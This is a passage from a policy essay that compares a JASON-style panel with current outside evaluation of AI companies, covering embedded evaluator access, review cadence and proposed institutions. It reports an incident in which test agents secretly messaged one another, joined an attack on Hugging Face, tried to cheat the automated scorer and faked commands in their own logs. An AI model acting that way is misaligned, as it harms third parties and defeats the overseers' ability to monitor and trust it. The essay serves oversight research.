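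In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

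Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both non-profits. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29, 16 days after the attack ended, and planned to spend two days there. They started with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 records chosen by a simpler, broader search. They spent six days on site in all, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and published on August 26. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

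The team's access had important limits. They could not run the model that had done most of the damage, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. The scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, although OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorized message boards in training as early as May. METR had wanted considerably more access for such investigations, including, according to The Decoder, the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

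OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the broad terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. JASON depends on its sponsors in a similar way, but an agency that dislikes JASON cannot take away its access to all the other agencies' secrets, whereas METR could get OpenAI's records only from OpenAI.

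Even complete records would not have settled everything, because agents had worked out how to make one command look like another in their own logs. At least 96 of the records contained faked commands, most of them small tests. But outside investigators will need ways to check a company's logs against other evidence, such as network traffic.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators are closer to inspectors than to JASON's members, because most work full time for evaluation organizations. But the terms of their access show what companies will currently let any outsider see.

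Anthropic went further than OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms of METR's access. Information about OpenAI's terms comes partly from its assessors, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | People and time | What they may see | Control over publication |
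|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six, with office space and company computers | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow cuts, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six, for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI may request cuts, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
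| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks | OpenAI's internal tests of model behavior | Will report to OpenAI and the public |

Critics thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody had access to Slack, where employees talk to one another. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluating team. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

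The objections are sound, because a list of approved employees lets a company keep its unhappiest staff away from the evaluators. But the evaluators' publication terms are already better in some respects than JASON's. In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff to post its evaluation of a new model (METR 2026). By October, it had the right to publish its findings on Anthropic without approval. JASON has never had that right, and its sponsors can keep a whole report secret. Apollo can also disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told its team, a right that would have been useful to Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell in 1970.

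A company that admits evaluators voluntarily chooses who they are and can still decline to renew the arrangement. Companies wouldn't choose the members of a JASON for AI, but they could still decline to renew its access unless the law obliged them to open their files. The EU's scientific panel comes closest to having such legal backing, since the Commission can demand documents on its behalf. Even with access, evaluators may be ignored. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may not amount to much if it carries little weight in decisions about development, and many JASON members could have said the same about their Vietnam reports.

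### One report a year

JASON's summer schedule is slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks, and the group's 2017 study of AI was out of date within months.

Testing each new model just before release isn't enough either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone cannot show. A committee that met in July to review last year's models would examine them even later than pre-release tests do.

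Evaluators have adapted to this pace. METR lists eight reviews of models, risk reports and monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI between March 12 and November 5, 2026, about one a month, not counting the Hugging Face investigation. For one, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new ones.

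That is about 30 working days, which a few JASON members could easily supply. JASON can also meet at short notice in winter, and members who already have clearances and contracts could start faster than a new committee. So the summer calendar rules out reviewing every model, but JASON could still study many slower questions, such as how to tell whether a model is concealing an ability during a test, whether a monitor can rely on the reasoning a model writes out, and what records a company should have to keep for investigators. The answers should stay useful through several models, though probably not for as long as the 1995 study has.

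### Nine working years

Part-time membership also limits how much work JASON can do. If each of its 70 members worked 30 days a year, they would provide 2,100 days, or about nine years of one person's work at 230 working days a year. At an assumed $1,200 a day, their fees would total about $2.5 million.

The number of days is an upper bound, because some members do not stay for the whole summer. The fee is a rougher guess. If JASON's 2004 rate had risen with inflation, it would now be about $1,450 a day, and the total would be about $3 million.

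The British AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical researchers. At 230 days each, they work at least 23,000 person-days a year, about eleven times JASON's maximum. JASON divides its time among about a dozen reports, so each gets at most about 175 person-days. Apollo's team of six will spend roughly 500 person-days at OpenAI alone.

A day from a leading scientist may be worth several from a junior researcher, and a panel that checks an institute's methods needs far fewer people than the institute. But people are only part of the cost of AI research. The $400,000 in credits that METR's team used in six days would pay for 333 days of members' time, or about a sixth of JASON's fees for the whole summer. A summer study in 1950 could do much of its work with blackboards and briefings, but an AI group without a lot of computing power could do little more than read other people's results.

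It would also need a secure place to work. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A group that held unreleased models would be a much more attractive target, and MITRE's guarded rooms for reading secret papers would not be enough to protect them.

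### Proposals for an AI counterpart

Published plans for an expert body on AI mostly follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments. A detailed plan based on JASON is hard to find. In October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues) called for a panel to assess the scientific evidence on AI safety. Mustafa Suleyman then ran the AI company Inflection, and Amodei was another of the seven signatories, so company heads helped design the body that would judge evidence about their products. A few months earlier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had suggested a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific agreement on topics such as dangerous capabilities and the effects of regulation.

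The closest current equivalent to these plans is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, the EU and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report endorses no policy. Governments are more likely to accept findings from a panel they helped to choose, an advantage JASON cannot offer. But the report relies mainly on published evidence, so governments cannot use it to see what is in a company's incident logs.

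The UN has considered a similar design. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 experts, and four working groups, each about the size of the committee. Together the committee and working groups would have 75 to 100 places for experts, more than JASON has. They would sit under a council of governments that would have trouble agreeing on anything sensitive. In August 2025 the General Assembly settled on a single panel of 40 experts.

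American proposals have favored full-time staff. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the Commerce Department's AI testing center and giving it special hiring rules, competitive pay and highly secure computers for studying frontier models. The center would also respond to emergencies, which professors with classes to teach can't reliably do. But its staff would have the weakness PSAC's members saw in agency scientists, who have to keep working for officials after giving them unwelcome advice.

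In 2006 Holbrow suggested reviving the summer study for homeland security, with private money and the National Academies as host, so that secrecy rules would not silence its members. A similar study of AI could publish freely and would not depend on a Pentagon contract. But it would have to negotiate with AI companies for access to everything it saw, as METR does, and no official would be expecting its findings.

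Letting such a group choose its own members would bring back an old complaint. AI safety researchers are a small circle, as the physicists of the 1950s were. METR, for example, grew out of the research center of Paul Christiano, who joined the British taskforce's board. People who doubt that advanced AI is especially dangerous could reasonably suspect that a self-selecting group would invite few of them. The founders might answer the complaint by including some skeptics from the start, which the organizers of the 1952 radar study failed to do.
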